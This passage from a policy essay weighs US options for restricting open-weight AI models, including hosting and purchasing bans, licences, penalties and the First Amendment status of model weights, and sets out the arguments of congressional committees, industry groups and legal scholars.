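Once a file is public, governments can still regulate the companies that store it, run it or buy products built on it.

| Measure | What it can achieve | Effect on someone who already has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by a repository | Makes the model harder to find | None, and the person can repost it |
| Ban on commercial hosting | Takes a large model away from people who can't run it themselves | None if they have enough hardware |
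| Ban on government purchase | Keeps the model out of agencies and their suppliers | None outside government work |
| Licence terms | Discourages law-abiding companies from forbidden uses | The developer can sue if it finds out |
| Penalties for misuse | Raises the risk of using any model for crime | The law still applies, but police have to find the person |

MacCarthy thinks a US ban on a dangerous open model could work better than critics expect, because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to US law. He compares such a ban with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

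MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the largest base models. Few people can run them themselves, so a hosting ban would cut off most potential users at once. A small uncensored model is much harder to control, because it fits on a laptop and people can share it privately. The United States also can't easily force Chinese sites such as ModelScope to remove files. MacCarthy recognises this problem and hopes that the two countries can cooperate on narrow risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

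Rules for hosts can also be less drastic than a ban. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers can publish a corrected version of an open model but can't make others adopt it. A government could require commercial hosts to install the corrected version, which would protect their customers even if private users kept the flawed one.

The Trump administration has considered several ways to limit Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration weighed an order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Such a rule might amount to a ban for a small host, because nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws.

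The administration also considered using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the administration had not used the list to punish Chinese developers for distillation. Listing a developer evidently doesn't make its published weights unavailable, since Zhipu was already on the list and its open models could still be obtained. Hugging Face's own staff ran one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in.

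Purchasing rules have more support. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November. Its 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

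A list like this would be especially useful for products built on base models. A company that does its own post-training can rename the model and change how it responds, so a customer may not know where the weights came from. But the list would depend on suppliers being honest, and a purchasing ban does not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

### Licences and penalties

A licence deters only people who care about being sued. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. Meta could not withdraw the weights and would struggle to enforce the licence against a foreign army. DeepSeek's base model has an MIT licence, which allows anyone to turn it into an assistant that never refuses requests.

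Penalties for fraud, hacking and other crimes don't depend on controlling access to the weights. They apply equally to someone who uses a leaked base model, an uncensored assistant or no AI at all. But they usually take effect after the harm, and when someone runs a private copy, there are no provider's logs to help investigators. Punishing someone after a biological attack would be a very poor substitute for preventing it.

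Gomes explains that companies offering a modified model can be liable for damage under the EU's revised rules on defective products. But under guidelines for the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computing power to count as significant, although it may be the change that matters most for safety.

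### The dispute over restricting open models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee argue for restriction partly by comparing AI models with Huawei's telephone equipment. American networks kept buying the equipment after official warnings because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be even harder to trace, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

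The committees also worry about hacking. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. They describe break-ins that autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

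The evidence on hacking is the strongest part of the committees' case, but their remedies are poorly suited to preventing it. Keeping Chinese models out of American government contracts would not have stopped an attacker in another country from using one against a Korean bank, and it would do nothing about an American open model with the same abilities. Purchasing rules are a better answer to the committees' other worry, that companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) shares this worry and argues that widespread use of Chinese models can spread security weaknesses even without any action by Beijing.

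Industry has mostly opposed broad limits. More than 230 technology companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter warning the government against them, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table". The three companies have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Microsoft rents out servers, and Meta has published many models.

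The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers at the start of December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports its argument that companies in many industries benefit from open models, partly through lower costs. The House committees don't really dispute this, but they disagree with the group about whether the savings are worth the risks. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models, and that no American open model could compete on both price and performance.

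Gomes argues instead that limits can push people into places where nobody supervises them. If a government closes the lawful routes to a model without offering a good alternative, some users will turn to informal copies, foreign hosts or smuggled chips. The poorest countries would lose most, because few of them can train a large model and many depend on adapting someone else's.

His evidence is suggestive but indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people ignore bans when a tool is useful, but those employees were using public AI services and risked little by breaking an office rule. A bank or hospital would probably obey a national law. MacCarthy and Gomes could both be right, since a ban might lead most companies to stop using a model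 while the most determined users continued in secret.

Those determined users matter most for base models. A ban would quickly stop much of the useful work by researchers and developers, but someone who wanted a model for crime could keep an old copy or use an uncensored assistant instead.

Some proposals favor competing with Chinese models over banning them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor generally protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government drop export controls that don't achieve their aims and pay more attention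 to companies that provide access to models.

An American open model would reduce dependence on China, but once published it would be just as hard to recall as a Chinese one. A safe harbor's effect on safety would depend on its conditions. If developers had to test a model with its refusals removed before they qualified, the safe harbor could encourage better testing without a ban.

As of early December 2026, the US seems to have no general ban on downloading, hosting or publishing open weights, whether Chinese or American. The House committees' proposals are recommendations, and companies can still lawfully build products on a Chinese base model.

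### Whether weights are speech

A US law requiring permission to publish weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get a licence before they speak. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

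Weights are a harder case than source code, because a programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand what the developer meant. In favor of treating weights as speech, researchers publish them to share and check findings, and a model's output is text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have required licensing systems for other kinds of speech to make decisions quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. The June directive would be a poor model for such a system because it arrived by confidential letter and took effect at once.

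Export law already makes some allowance for speech. Harvard Law Review describes an exemption for published software and a separate law that stops the president from using sanctions to block "informational materials". Legion Legaltech argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers were such materials. Both provisions help someone who has openly published a model more than they help a laboratory that keeps its weights secret.

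The free-speech argument may be weaker for a base model than for a finished one. A company that trains an assistant to follow a written set of values has a fairly good claim to be expressing something through that assistant. A base model mostly reflects patterns in other people's writing, although its developer chose which writing to include. But a researcher who publishes a base model so that others can study it has a different free-speech argument, based on the freedom to share scientific work.
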